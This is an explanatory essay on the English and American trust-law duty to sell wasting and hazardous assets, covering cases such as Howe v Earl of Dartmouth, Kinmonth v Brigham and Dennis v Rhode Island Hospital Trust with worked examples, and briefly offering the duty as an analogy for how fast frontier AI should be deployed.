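# The trustee's duty to sell wasting and hazardous assets, applied to risky AI deployment

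## Trusts for successive beneficiaries, and the question about AI

A trust is an arrangement in which a person or body, the trustee, holds property for the benefit of others and owes them duties in managing it. English courts invented trusts, which spread across the common-law world partly because they let one fund benefit several people in turn. In a typical family trust, a man leaves his investments to a trustee, who must pay the income to his widow for life and then transfer the investments to the children. Trustees of such funds long had a duty to sell certain assets that paid the widow well but used up or endangered what the children would inherit. Lawyers trace the duty to an English case of 1802, *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth*, and Parliament abolished it for new trusts in 2013.

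The widow in this example is the income beneficiary. Lawyers also call her the life tenant because her right lasts for life. The children, who receive the capital when her right ends, are the remaindermen, an old word that covers daughters as well as sons. Capital is the trust property itself, and income is what it yields. The official notes to the *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* compare capital to a tree and income to its fruit, with an office block and its rent as the example.

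The comparison of capital to a tree and income to its fruit fails when bearing fruit kills the tree. *Capital and Income in Trusts* (2009), a report by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, sets beside this comparison the economist J. R. Hicks's definition of a person's income as the most they can spend in a week without expecting to be poorer at the end of it. By that definition, some of what looks like income from such an asset is really capital.

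### A lease and a bond

Suppose the trustee has £100,000 to invest and can buy either a bond or a lease. The bond pays 4 per cent a year and keeps its value. The lease gives the trust the use of a building for ten more years. The trust lets the building to a shopkeeper for £15,000 a year, but when the lease ends, the building goes back to its owner and the trust has nothing. Rent counts in law as income, so unless a special rule applies, the whole £15,000 belongs to the widow.

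| £100,000 held for ten years | Widow, each year | Widow, in total | Children, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond at 4 per cent | £4,000 | £40,000 | £100,000 |
| Lease at 15 per cent | £15,000 | £150,000 | nothing |
| Lease, with part of the rent kept back | about £6,670 | about £66,700 | £100,000 |

A widow who expects to live about ten years will want the lease, and her children will want the bond. How much the children lose under the lease depends on when she dies. If she dies after four years, they inherit the remaining six years of rent, or £90,000. If she lives into the eleventh year, they inherit nothing from the lease and her own income stops, so a long-lived income beneficiary also has reason to worry about it.

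In the bottom row of the table, the trustee keeps the lease but holds back about £8,330 of each year's rent and invests it at 4 per cent. After ten years this fund, called an amortisation reserve, has grown to £100,000 and replaces the value the lease has lost. The widow receives £6,670 a year, which is still more than the bond would pay her and is roughly what Hicks would have counted as the income of the lease.

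Overall, the lease is the better asset. Someone who owned it outright and reinvested every payment at 4 per cent would have about £180,000 after ten years, compared with £148,000 from the bond. But in a trust, one person receives all of the yield while others bear all of the loss.

Returns of this size are realistic. *In re the Estate of Hopkins* (Delehanty, 1939), a New York probate ruling, described an earlier case, *Frankel v Farmers' Loan and Trust Co*, in which a man left three leaseholds worth $158,706 that brought in $22,637 a year, a little over 14 per cent. His widow was to have the income for life, then his daughter, and then the daughter's issue. The court let the income beneficiaries keep all the income because it read the will as putting the wife and daughter ahead of everyone after them. Delehanty reached the same result for a widow's share of oil and gas royalties. The duty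 to protect the remaindermen was a default that gave way when the person who made the trust evidently wanted something else.

A wasting asset is property that ends or loses value with time or use. *Reserves Against the Depreciation of Real Property Held by a Trustee* (Capron, 1951) quotes a list from the trust scholar Austin Scott that includes leases, royalties, patents, mines, oil wells, quarries and farm implements. American statutes now tend to use the term "liquidating asset", which California's *Probate Code section 16349* defines as one whose value will shrink or end because it is expected to produce receipts for only a limited time.

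The category of wasting property has no sharp boundary. Capron noted that courts did not class buildings as wasting, although buildings decay, and an anonymous law-review writer had objected that the difference between buildings and wasting property was one of degree. For property inside the category, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Trusts* gave the trustee a choice between building up a reserve out of income, as in the bottom row of the table, and selling. Lawyers use the term "conversion" for selling an unsuitable asset and reinvesting the proceeds in a suitable one.

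A hazardous asset is property whose high yield comes with a serious risk of losing the capital. Suppose £100,000 of shares in a shipping venture pay 12 per cent a year, with a one in twenty chance each year that the venture collapses before paying that year's dividend. Over ten years the widow would receive about £91,500 on average, more than double what the bond would give her. But the venture has about a 40 per cent chance of collapsing within that time and leaving the children nothing, so they would receive about £60,000 on average instead of a safe £100,000. The combined average is slightly higher for the shares than for the bond (£151,500 against £140,000), so a single owner willing to take risks might well buy them.

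English lawyers usually use "wasting" and "hazardous" together. The Law Commission's 2004 consultation paper, also called *Capital and Income in Trusts*, defines "wasting or hazardous" investments as those that could harm the remainderman through a dramatic fall in value while the income beneficiary is liable to receive an unusually large return. Both parts of the definition matter, because an asset that endangers the capital and pays the income beneficiary nothing extra is just a bad investment, which the ordinary rules already deal with.

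### Prudence and impartiality

A trustee who buys the lease or the shipping shares may breach the duty of prudence by taking a risk that is not sensible for the fund, or the separate duty of impartiality by giving the gain to one class of beneficiary and leaving the loss with another. Buying the lease in the table is prudent but not impartial, at least when the widow takes all the rent.

Cotton LJ, an English appeal judge, drew much the same distinction in 1886, in a passage that the Law Commission quoted. He said that trustees, unlike a man investing his own money, may not choose a larger income now over a safer investment, because they have to preserve the capital for later beneficiaries while still providing a reasonable income for the current ones.

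The distinction between imprudence and unfairness can decide cases. In *Dennis v. Rhode Island Hosp. Trust Nat. Bank* (1984), a federal appeal about a family trust, the First Circuit upheld a finding that the trustee had acted "not imprudently, but unfairly". The trustee argued that the criticism relied on hindsight, because nobody could have known when to sell. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of imprudence, since the buyer in any sale is more optimistic about the asset than the seller, and a court can hardly expect the trustee to have known which of them was right.

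It is a much weaker answer to a charge of favouritism. The First Circuit gave the example of a trustee who overplants farmland for years, which raises the income but ruins the soil. The charge holds if the trustee knows, or plainly ought to know, that the present course will injure the remaindermen, even without a forecast of land prices.

Sometimes fairness between beneficiaries, rather than prudence, decides whether a trustee must sell. CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, a chapter in an American law textbook, reprints a 1945 New Jersey case about a trust of some $3 million. Just over half of the money was in tax-exempt bonds that had risen in price. Selling them would have added about $231,000 to the capital before tax, mainly benefiting the dead man's great-grandchildren, who were all minors and might never inherit. The widow and her daughter shared the income, and their lawyers calculated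 that a sale would cut the widow's after-tax income by 58 per cent and the daughter's by 46 per cent. Both the old bonds and the government bonds that would have replaced them were safe. The judge thought that every expert in the case would probably have advised an individual investing personal funds to sell. He nevertheless held that the trustee had no duty to do so, because the remote heirs would have gained at the expense of the widow, the daughter and the daughter's grown children.

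Impartiality protects present beneficiaries as well as future ones. The same chapter reprints *Sturgis v Stinson*, where the property favoured the later beneficiaries. A Virginia doctor left his widow the income of his estate for life, with the rest to his children from an earlier marriage. Three-quarters of the estate was a farm worth $1.5 million, and the most it ever paid her in a year was $1,265.99, less than a tenth of one per cent. The children wanted to keep it. Virginia's highest court sided with the widow and adopted the rule that a trustee must sell, within a reasonable time, property that yields far too little. Two judges dissented on the ground that the doctor knew what he owned when he wrote the will.

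Trustees can be impartial without giving beneficiaries equal shares. In a 1988 case against National Westminster Bank, which the Law Commission also discussed, Hoffmann J preferred to say that trustees must "act fairly" when an investment affects classes of beneficiaries differently, rather than picture them holding a pair of scales. He left them wide discretion in deciding how to act fairly. American statutes are about as open-ended. The section on *Impartiality* in the Colorado Revised Statutes (1995) requires trustees to act impartially and take account of any differing interests. According to the official comment, this duty derives from the duty of loyalty, and prudence also requires attention to conflicts between income and capital. Impartiality and prudence therefore overlap, though a trustee can still satisfy one and breach the other.

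Underpaying the widow is easier to repair than overpaying her. A trustee who has paid her too little can make it up to her from the fund. Money overpaid to her is usually gone, as CALI's notes on these cases point out, and the trustee may have to compensate the children personally. The notes give this as one reason trustees often favour the remaindermen, despite their duty to be even-handed.

### People now and people later

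Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and fast deployment means releasing and using them about as soon as they work, before anyone understands or controls their risks well. A steward is whoever decides how fast and on what terms this happens, such as a laboratory's board or a government, judged as if it were a trustee. People living now resemble income beneficiaries because they receive the early yield of products, profits, and any cures that fast deployment brings in time to help people who are ill today. Later people resemble remaindermen because they take what is left, including any lasting damage to institutions or to human control over these systems. They cannot speak for themselves, much like the great-grandchildren in the New Jersey case.

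The analogy is loose in places because the interests of present and future people overlap. A catastrophe would also hurt people living now, just as the widow loses her dividends if the shipping venture collapses, and later people would share in some of the gains from early progress. A small child today belongs to both groups. A charity may be the closer comparison. The Law Commission observed that the beneficiary of a charitable trust is the public at large, and that the same individuals may benefit now and in the future. The trustees must still decide how much to spend on today's purposes and how much value to keep for later ones, but they are not choosing between two rival groups of claimants.

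All of this is argument by analogy. No court has applied the duty to sell wasting and hazardous assets to AI, and no laboratory or government legally holds humanity's prospects on trust. The New York courts settled the leasehold and oil royalty cases by consulting the will to determine whom its maker wanted to favour, but there is no will to consult about AI.

Legal scholars have applied ideas from trust law to AI for other purposes. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains how to design and audit AI systems whose operators owe duties of loyalty and care to the people they serve. It describes impartiality as a duty to balance several people's interests without self-interest or favouritism. The paper covers how a system should treat those people, not how quickly it should be released.

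Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, wrote about trusts for pets, purposes and the upkeep of AI companions. In her account, trusts traditionally needed identifiable beneficiaries so that somebody with a legal claim could watch the trustee. If she is right, the comparison with AI deployment has a gap, because the New Jersey court could appoint a guardian and a lawyer for the great-grandchildren, but nobody holds either role for people who will live in the next century.

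Two questions remain. The first is whether fast AI deployment is a wasting or hazardous asset, one that gives people more now by using up or endangering what later people would inherit. The second is what a steward would have to do to convert it if it is, since a trustee can sell a lease and buy a bond, but there is no such market for the pace of a technology.

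## Howe v Earl of Dartmouth and the duty to sell

In *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth*, a man's will left most of his personal estate, meaning his property other than land, to his wife for her life and then to other people. The estate included terminable annuities, which pay a fixed sum each year until a set date. If his executors kept the annuities, the widow would collect the payments, but the annuities might run out before the others inherited them.

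Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, ruled in 1802 that the executors must convert the property into the "3 per cents", government stock that paid 3 per cent a year. The widow could receive the interest on the stock but not the larger payments from the annuities. For a loan secured on land, the court would first inquire whether a sale would benefit everyone concerned.

The wording of the will mattered. The testator (the maker of the will) had left his wife the use of a fund that happened to contain annuities. If he had left her named annuities instead, she could have enjoyed them as they stood, without a sale. *Conway v. Shea* (Crosby, 1933), a Massachusetts ruling about a truck bought on credit, cited the 1802 case for the point that a gift of everything except certain furniture is still a general gift.

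Lord Eldon gave little explanation, but he did describe how a sale could protect either the life tenant or the other beneficiaries. In a passage that Donges (1933) quoted in *Gaede v. Carroll*, a New Jersey appeal, he said that selling property that gives the life tenant too much protects the others, while selling property that might never pay the life tenant anything gives that person interest on its present worth at once. *Commentary on the Rules of Conversion of Trust Funds*, an article in a law-school journal, is therefore a little unfair in saying that the whole principle seems to rest on one line of the judgment, that any advantage "ought not to accrue to the tenant for life". The article adds that later courts stretched the principle well beyond the case Lord Eldon was deciding.

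Even the longer passage describes a fair result without explaining why a court may impose it. People can leave their property as unfairly as they like, so judges needed a reason that came from the will itself. They relied on the testator's presumed intention, reasoning that a testator who left one fund to several people in turn wanted each of them to benefit from it. In 1901 Cozens-Hardy J described this as an intention that they should "enjoy the same thing", a phrase the Law Commission used a century later to explain the rule.

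The judges were thinking of value when they used the phrase. Taken literally, it would let a trustee keep a ten-year lease, because the widow and the children would enjoy exactly the same thing, one after the other, until it expired. Hoar, the Massachusetts judge who decided *Kinmonth v Brigham* in 1862, wrote that each successor should receive the fund in the same condition and with the same productive capacity, which requires fixing its value when the first person's right begins. On that reading, a trustee may have to sell an object to preserve its value.

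Probably few testators thought this way. A man who leaves his widow the income from everything may well care more about her than about whoever takes the property after her, as the New York courts concluded in the leasehold and oil royalty cases. In the High Court of Australia's *Michael v. Callil* (1945), Latham CJ acknowledged that courts had readily found an intention to exclude the rule. But he also quoted an 1878 English decision that put the burden of showing that intention on whoever wanted to exclude the rule. So if the will was silent or unclear, the trustee had to sell.

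### When a trustee had to sell

Lawyers divide the rule in *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth* into two branches. The first concerns the duty to sell, and the second concerns the life tenant's income until the sale. As the Law Commission set it out, the first branch applied only if all of the following were true:

- The property belonged to the residue, which is what remains of a dead person's estate after debts, taxes and gifts of particular things or sums.
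- It was personal property.
- A will left it to people in succession.
- It was an unauthorised investment, meaning that neither the law nor the terms of the trust allowed the trustee to make it.
- It was wasting or hazardous.

An authorised investment escaped the first branch even if it was wasting or hazardous, as Vaisey J confirmed in *Re Gough* (1957). This made little difference in 1802, when hardly anything was authorised. English courts generally accepted only the 3 per cents as safe and permanent, and tended to treat every other investment as wasting. The Law Commission thought the exemption originally rested on an assumption that anything on the short approved list would be fair to both classes of beneficiary. That assumption failed as the list grew, which is partly why the rule was repealed.

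A specific gift fell outside the rule because the testator had chosen that particular asset. If a will leaves "my lease of the shop" to a widow for life and then to a son, the son takes whatever is left of the lease. Trusts made during a person's lifetime fell outside the first branch for much the same reason, since someone who puts particular shares into a trust has chosen them.

According to one Canadian decision, *Re Smith* (1971), the general duty of impartiality could still require a sale in such a trust. A man transferred shares in the Imperial Oil Company to a trustee, who was to pay the income to the man's mother for life and then return the capital to him if he outlived her. The shares rose in value but paid her little compared with bonds or mortgages. When the trustee raised this with the son, he asked it not to sell, and it complied.

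The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the trustee had breached its duty to keep an even hand, although the shares were an authorised investment and the trust gave the trustee absolute discretion to keep them. The Law Commission considered this the right result in principle but could not reconcile it with the earlier cases.

The exception for land had a weaker basis. Lord Eldon treated every gift of land in a will as specific, however general its wording. That reason lapsed in 1837, when Parliament allowed land to form part of the residue, but the exception survived. In *Lottman v Stanford*, Wilson JA of the Ontario Court of Appeal tried to extend the duty to land, remarking that land was not the "sacred cow" in Canada that it was in England. The Supreme Court of Canada refused in 1980 because it thought that changing so old a rule should be left to the legislature.

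A testator could also exclude the duty by showing a contrary intention. In *Alcock v Sloper* (1833), which Latham CJ discussed, the will gave the testator's wife a life interest and put off the sale until after her death. The court inferred that he meant her to have the actual income, even from annuities that were running out.

Many wills gave trustees a power to postpone sale, and its effect depended on whether the will also ordered them to sell. If the will did not order a sale, the power prevented a court from implying a duty to sell, as Kekewich J held in *Re Bates* (1907), because a trustee cannot have both an obligation to sell and complete freedom not to. If the will did order a sale, a power to delay it for a better price did not remove the duty to sell or the limit on the life tenant's income. The trustees also had to exercise the power deliberately, and the Court of Appeal held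 in *Rowlls v Bebb* (1900) that merely failing to sell did not count.

### Kinmonth v Brigham

American courts adopted the duty without the English list of approved investments. A chief justice of Massachusetts had already observed that the United States had no public securities that would satisfy an English court, and the state's trustees had only to act in good faith and with sound discretion. In *Harvard College v Amory*, the Massachusetts court had let trustees hold shares in a manufacturing company and an insurance company and pay all the dividends to a widow, though the will expressly allowed such investments. Because Massachusetts trustees had such latitude, it was unclear how much of *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth* would apply there.

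David Kinmonth put $50,000 into a four-year trading partnership in 1858. He was to receive half the profits and bear half the losses, up to the amount he had invested. He died in February 1860, leaving the residue of his estate to trustees, who were to keep it safely invested and pay his widow a third of the net income each year. The executors received $158,558.44 from the partnership, and the widow argued that everything above the original $50,000 was income.

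Hoar rejected her argument. He held that trustees with a general duty to invest may not "select a wasting or hazardous investment for the sake of greater present profit". They also may not put off income to build up capital. The same standard applied to property they received from the dead man, so they had to convert any asset that the court would not have approved buying.

Under the Massachusetts version of the duty, whether a trustee could hold an asset at all depended largely on whether it was wasting or hazardous. Massachusetts trustees had to judge the asset itself, while English trustees could consult a list first. The Massachusetts version is therefore the more useful precedent for an asset that no list has covered.

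The partnership was hazardous even though it had succeeded. Hoar compared it to a whaling voyage, which may bring in money along the way but still suffer later losses that require the owner to pay it all back. The whole investment remained at risk until the partners settled their affairs, so he would not treat the early profits as ordinary income. The investment had also risen above $50,000 in value by the time Kinmonth died, because it included a share in an established business and a right to the other partners' work for a fixed period.

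Hoar divided each payment into capital and income. The capital was the sum that, invested at 6 per cent compound interest from the date of death, would have grown to the amount of the payment by the day it arrived. The rest was income. A payment of $10,600 one year after the death would therefore divide into $10,000 of capital and $600 of income.

The widow lost most of what she had claimed. Even if all the money had arrived when the partnership's term ended, about two and a half years after her husband died, only about $22,000 of it would have been income. Her third would have been about $7,000, compared with the $36,000 she wanted. But she would receive a third of the income from the enlarged capital for the rest of her life.

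### The life tenant's income until the sale

The second branch of the English rule limited what the life tenant could take from an unsuitable asset before the trustee sold it. It covered more trusts than the first branch because it applied wherever trustees had a duty to sell, including a duty under the trust's terms or a statute. The life tenant received a fixed rate of interest on the asset's estimated value, whatever the asset paid.

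The rate was supposed to reflect what authorised investments of the same value would yield. Courts varied it in the nineteenth century, but the Law Commission found that every reported decision since 1920 had used 4 per cent. The most recent was from 1962.

Farwell J worked out how to make the payments in *Re Fawcett* (1940). Suppose that a trustee with a duty to sell holds £100,000 of shares in a shipping venture, which pay £12,000 in the first year. The widow receives £4,000, and the trustee adds the other £8,000 to capital and puts it into authorised investments. She is also entitled to the actual income from those investments, so if they pay 4 per cent, she gets another £320 a year.

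In the second year the shares pay only £3,000. The widow receives all of it and is still owed £1,000. The trustee may not take that £1,000 from capital, including the £8,000 set aside the year before. It can come only from a later year's surplus or from the price of the shares when the trustee sells them. If the shares pay £6,000 in the third year, the widow receives her £4,000 plus the £1,000 she is owed, and the remaining £1,000 goes to capital.

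| Year | Shares pay | Widow receives from the shares | Added to capital | Still owed to widow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £12,000 | £4,000 | £8,000 | nothing |
| Second | £3,000 | £3,000 | nothing | £1,000 |
| Third | £6,000 | £5,000 | £1,000 | nothing |

Over the three years the widow has received £12,000 from the shares, exactly 4 per cent a year, but some of it came late. The trustee could make up the shortfall from a bad year with income from a later good year, but not with money already saved for the children. If the shares had paid £3,000 in the first year and £12,000 in the second, the trustee would have made up her shortfall a year sooner.

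Farwell J also held that trustees should take all the unauthorised investments together when working out the surplus or shortfall. Suppose there are two, each worth £50,000, and one pays £5,000 while the other pays nothing. The widow is due £4,000, so she is paid in full and £1,000 is left over. If the trustee treated the investments separately, she would receive only £2,000 that year and have to wait for the rest.

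The widow therefore received only an ordinary income from an asset that paid much more. But the cap did not make the asset safer, and only a sale could protect most of the capital. If the shipping venture paid £12,000 a year for five years and then collapsed, the trustee would have saved £40,000 for the children and lost £100,000.

The cap was also an imprecise way to share the yield of a wasting asset over a long period. If the second branch applied to the ten-year lease that costs £100,000 and brings in £15,000 a year, and the trustee never found a buyer, £11,000 would go to capital every year. With that money invested at 4 per cent, the widow's income would rise from £4,000 in the first year to £7,960 in the tenth, for a total of £59,800. The children would inherit £110,000. An amortisation reserve would have left them £10,000 less and given her about £6,900 more. The cap was a reasonable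 stopgap, but it increasingly favoured the children if a sale took many years.

A 1925 statute let life tenants receive the actual rent from leaseholds until they were sold, but Parliament repealed that provision in 1996. According to the official notes to the *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013*, the second branch covered unauthorised wasting or hazardous leaseholds, but not freehold land.

The second branch also applied only to the trust's original assets. If the trustee sold the shipping shares and wrongly bought another unauthorised investment, the life tenant could keep its actual income, and the remainderman had to recover any loss of capital from the trustee personally. A life tenant could therefore receive more income after a trustee's breach of duty than during a lawful delay in selling, which is hard to defend if the rule is meant to be fair to both.

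### The time allowed for a sale

Courts treated a year from the death as a reasonable time for executors to carry out the duty to sell, so they valued unsold assets as if they had been sold on the first anniversary. If an asset fell in value from £100,000 to £90,000 during that year, the life tenant's fixed income, at 4%, would be £3,600 a year instead of £4,000.

If the trustees had a power to postpone the sale, there was no longer any reason to treat the assets as sold on the anniversary. In *Re Parry* (1947), Romer J therefore used the value at the date of death, which the Law Commission explained as a choice made for lack of a better date. For trusts set up during the settlor's lifetime, where no such year applied, the Law Commission thought the likely date was the day the trust began.

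Trustees could take longer than a year to sell property that was secure and paid well but would fetch a poor price in a hurried sale. In *Meyer v Simonsen* (1852), which Donges quoted, an English court held that trustees should not sell such property immediately. They should value it, pay the life tenant 4 per cent of that value and invest the rest of the income for the remainderman. Because this capped the life tenant's income, the court could allow a delay without letting the life tenant profit from it.

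*Gaede v. Carroll* was about a delay the testator had planned. J. Mortimer Coward owned two shoe shops in New York and one in Boston when he died in March 1928. His will directed the executor to carry on the business for as long as this seemed best for the estate, up to two years, and then sell it. The executor agreed to a sale in April 1930, just over two years after the death. By then the business had made more than $800,000 in profit, though it had owed nearly that much when Coward died.

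Coward's widow, who was entitled to the income from a third of the residue, claimed her share of the profits. A lower court agreed with her, but New Jersey's highest court did not. It read the instruction to keep the shops open as meant to help them sell well, and found no sign that Coward had intended her to have the trading profits in the meantime. It allowed her interest on a third of the residue, valued at the date of his death, until she remarried in March 1930. After that, the will gave her the income from a fund of $500,000.

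### Property that pays nothing yet

Some assets favour the remainderman because they pay nothing now and a large sum later. A trust may own a life insurance policy on a living person, or a right to inherit property after that person's death. Selling such an asset early usually brings a poor price, so the trustees may sensibly decide to wait. But the widow receives no income from it while they do, and if the whole sum then went to capital, she would not be compensated for the income she had missed.

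Chitty J dealt with this problem in *Re Earl of Chesterfield's Trusts* (1883). When the money arrives, the trustees work out what sum, invested at compound interest when the trust began, would have grown to the amount received. They keep that sum as capital and pay the rest to the life tenant as overdue income. If *R* is the amount received, *r* the rate of interest and *n* the number of years, the capital is *R* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*n*.

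Suppose an insurance policy pays £30,000 after three years. At 4 per cent, and ignoring income tax, the capital is £30,000 ÷ 1.04³, or £26,669.89, and the widow receives the other £3,330.11. The Law Commission used the same example but misprinted the first figure as £26,699.89, which would make the total £30 too high.

Hoar had used this calculation at 6 per cent two decades earlier. He applied it to debts that paid no interest until they fell due, where it protects the life tenant, and to Kinmonth's lucrative partnership, where it protects the remainderman. It can do both because it gives the life tenant the return on a sensible investment of the same value.

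*Michael v. Callil* involved both problems. Martha Michael's son Wadya was due to receive the income from his late father's estate from her death until his own. He went bankrupt, and in 1927 she bought this right from the official in charge of his bankruptcy. When she died in 1939, her trustees began to receive about £2,500 a year from it. The asset was wasting because the payments would stop when Wadya died, and most of its value also lay in future payments.

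Under her will, the trustees had to sell the residue, invest the proceeds and accumulate the income during Wadya's life, but they could spend income on Wadya, his wife and two grandchildren in the meantime. After his death a granddaughter was to have most of the income for her life, and her children were to have the capital. If the £2,500 a year counted wholly as income, the trustees could spend it all, and there might be little left for the granddaughter or her children, because the rest of the residue was worth only about £1,400 before debts and legacies.

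Latham CJ would have used the formula from *Re Earl of Chesterfield's Trusts* at 4 per cent. A £2,500 payment received one year after Martha Michael's death would have been about £2,404 capital and £96 income, while the same payment received after ten years would have been about £1,689 capital and £811 income. His approach would have let the trustees support the family a little more each year while they built up a fund for those who came later.

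The other five judges of the High Court of Australia disagreed and treated all the payments as income that the trustees could spend. The will let the trustees postpone the sale, which Rich J thought would not have been enough on its own to displace the duty to sell. But it also let them keep the estate in whatever investments it contained when she died. Dixon J explained the difference. Trustees who may delay a sale only to get a better price must still treat the asset as one they are going to sell. A broad enough power to keep the asset can make it an authorised investment, and the life tenant may then take the income it actually pays.

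## Dennis v Rhode Island Hospital Trust and the buildings consumed for income

When Alice Sullivan died in 1909, she owned shares in several commercial buildings in central Providence, Rhode Island. Her will left them to her husband for life and then to a bank as trustee. The bank was to pay the net income to her children and their descendants until 21 years after the last child's death, and then divide the property among the family. Her husband died in 1920 and her last surviving child in 1970, so the trust was due to end in 1991.

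In 1974 two of her great-grandchildren, Robert and William Dennis, sued the bank for mismanaging the buildings. They would inherit the capital if they lived until 1991. In 1983 the federal trial judge, Francis Boyle, decided that the bank had favoured the income beneficiaries over the remaindermen, although he found no evidence of bad faith. The First Circuit upheld almost all of his judgment the following year.

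The trust's main assets were shares in three buildings that dated from before 1900. The bank sold each share for less than it had been worth in 1920.

| Building | Trust's share | Value of share in 1920 | Year of sale | Trust received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | one quarter | $56,610 | 1945 | $43,589 |
| Wheaton-Anthony | one eighth | $65,290 | 1970 | $39,712 |
| Alice | one quarter | $221,010 | 1979 | $90,234 |

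Boyle put the trust's total assets in 1920 at $357,230. He seems to have counted $7,160 of houses twice, since the accounts attached to his judgment start at $350,070. By the end of 1982 the capital had fallen to $162,700, less than half of either figure, even before adjusting for inflation. Over the same 62 years the income beneficiaries received $1,092,514, or about $17,600 a year.

Some of that income went to the brothers' mother, who was an income beneficiary from 1929 until she died in 1972. Her estate also claimed damages, but Boyle rejected the claim because she had gained from the conduct her sons complained about.

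### How the bank ran the buildings

The bank handed most of the work of running the buildings to other companies. In 1924 it agreed to a 99-year lease of the Wheaton-Anthony Building. In 1927 it and the other owners leased out the Alice Building for 40 years from 1934, with options for another 40. A Rhode Island court approved both leases. The lessees sublet the space and left repairs to the subtenants. Judging by the incomplete evidence that survived, the lessees kept about half of the gross rents.

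Over the following decades the bank repeatedly accepted less rent than the leases required, with the income beneficiaries' agreement but without going back to the court. It was also lax about enforcing repairs. Boyle found little spending on improvements after 1920 apart from about $86,000 in 1948 and 1949, mainly for lifts and electrical work in the Alice Building and for payments that the Wheaton-Anthony lease required.

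The bank had some excuse. Breyer (1984) acknowledged in the First Circuit's judgment on the appeal, *Robert B. Dennis v. Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank*, that during the Depression it was hard to find tenants who would both pay a high rent and look after a building.

From time to time the bank suggested a sale. The income beneficiaries either objected or said they would agree if the proceeds brought in the same income, and the bank then dropped the subject. Their condition was nearly impossible to meet, because by the bank's own evidence the rents returned as much as twice what bonds did. Boyle pointed out that managing the trust was the bank's duty alone. The Ontario trustee that kept the Imperial Oil shares had made a similar mistake when it let one beneficiary decide.

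The bank gave the beneficiaries no account of the trust for 55 years. It obtained valuations only when a transaction required one, and in the later years no officer seemed to know who was responsible for deciding whether to sell. It sold only when circumstances forced it to. The main tenant of the Jones Building was threatening to leave, a co-owner of the Wheaton-Anthony Building had gone to court to divide the ownership, and the company leasing the Alice Building had become insolvent.

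The bank also had conflicts of interest. It was trustee of other trusts that owned parts of the same buildings, it had lent money to one of the companies leasing them, and it owned a competing building nearby. Boyle thought these ties might have made a sale awkward but called this speculation. He awarded nothing for them because nobody had shown what they cost the trust.

### Unfairness without imprudence

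Boyle partly mixed prudence with impartiality. At one point he wrote that the real issue was when a prudent man would have sold. This gave the bank an obvious argument on appeal, because courts do not use hindsight to judge a trustee's prudence. The FDIC's *Fiduciary Law Excerpts or Digest of Applicable Laws, Regulations and Principles* (2025), part of the American bank regulator's manual for its examiners, states that a trustee is not liable for an investment's later loss of value if a prudent man would have made the investment at the time.

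Breyer accepted the rule but read the trial judgment as essentially a finding that the bank had acted unfairly, and that finding did not depend on whether the bank had predicted the property market correctly.

The family's own investment is good evidence that keeping the buildings was not obviously foolish. In 1953 the brothers' father and grandmother paid $36,000 of their own money for a small share in the Alice Building, which sold for only $15,470 in 1979. Like the bank, they misjudged the market. But the father and grandmother were entitled to both the rent and the sale price of their share, so they did not have to treat two groups fairly, as the bank did.

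Breyer's example of the overplanted farm shows why the bank's defence failed. Suppose careful farming would bring in $4,000 a year indefinitely, while overplanting would bring in $9,000 a year for fifteen years and leave the soil useless. Even without knowing what farmland will cost in fifteen years, the trustee knows that ruined land will be worth less than good land and that the remaindermen will inherit it.

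A rule in an older version of the FDIC manual leads to the same result. Under it, a trustee with successive beneficiaries may not make an otherwise proper investment that unduly favours one of them at the expense of another.

The Providence buildings are a less clear case than the farm. Their value fell partly because the bank did not maintain and modernise them, which it could see for itself, and partly because businesses were leaving the city centre, which it would have had to forecast. Breyer listed the changing neighbourhood alongside the high rents, the upkeep problem and the age of the buildings, but did not work out how much of the loss each had caused. The hindsight defence was stronger than he allowed against the part of the loss that came from the neighbourhood.

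### How buildings became wasting assets

The rule in *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth* would not have helped the brothers, because it did not apply to land. American law on wasting assets was not an obvious fit either, because the standard example is a lease, which runs out however well the trustee manages it.

James Gay died in 1893 and left his estate in trust for his wife, then his children and finally his grandchildren. In 1921 Kemp, a judge in Hawaii, ruled on two leases in the trust. One was worth $5,000 at the start. The trustees collected $34,854 from it and paid everything to the wife and children, so nothing was left of it for the grandchildren when it expired in 1908. Kemp decided that the trustees had to account for the lease.

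He let them keep the other lease and continue to pay out all the rent, although the lease was losing about $5,000 in value a year. Under the will, they were to run a ranch on that land for as long as it was profitable, and to sell only if they thought a sale would benefit the trust.

Boyle thought the bank had in practice turned the trust's shares in the buildings into wasting assets, though he accepted that they might not technically qualify. The bank had signed long leases, given up almost all control, failed to enforce repairs and agreed to one rent cut after another while trying to satisfy the income beneficiaries. The buildings were already at least twenty years old in 1920, so it must have known that time alone would probably reduce their value.

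Breyer said that the bank's payments to the income beneficiaries in a sense "ate away the trust's capital". The bank could pay out so much because it was letting the property deteriorate. If it had renovated and modernised the buildings, the income beneficiaries would have received less, but the remaindermen might have inherited property that could still earn a reasonable rent. On this reasoning, whether an asset is wasting can depend on how the trustee uses it as well as on the kind of asset it is.

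### Holding back part of the rent

The bank did not necessarily have to sell. Under section 232 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* (1959), however much income a property produces, a trustee may not keep it if it is certain or likely to lose value, unless there is an adequate amortisation reserve. Under an official comment on section 239, which covers wasting assets, a trustee who holds a building used for business must ordinarily set aside part of the income for depreciation and obsolescence.

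It is doubtful that the bank should have known about this duty in 1950. According to Capron, the first *Restatement*, published in 1935, did not deal with the depreciation of buildings. He found that courts in New York and several other places generally neither required nor allowed a trustee to hold back rent to cover it.

Courts gave several reasons for letting a life tenant under a trust keep all the rent after ordinary repairs. Someone who owned a life interest in a building directly, without a trust, could already do so. The courts also reasoned that nobody could say how long a building would last, and that the testator usually cared most about the person receiving the income. Capron considered this last argument one of the best. He was less persuaded by the argument that remaindermen should bear any depreciation because they benefit when property rises in value. He answered that a depreciation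 reserve is meant to cover the wearing out of the building, which is unrelated to market movements.

The strongest argument for a reserve came from Judge McGarey of New York in *In re the Accounting of Pershan* (1949). He reasoned that a tenant's rent includes a payment for wear on the building. If a trustee pays out everything left after the bills, the income beneficiary receives part of the building's value along with the true income.

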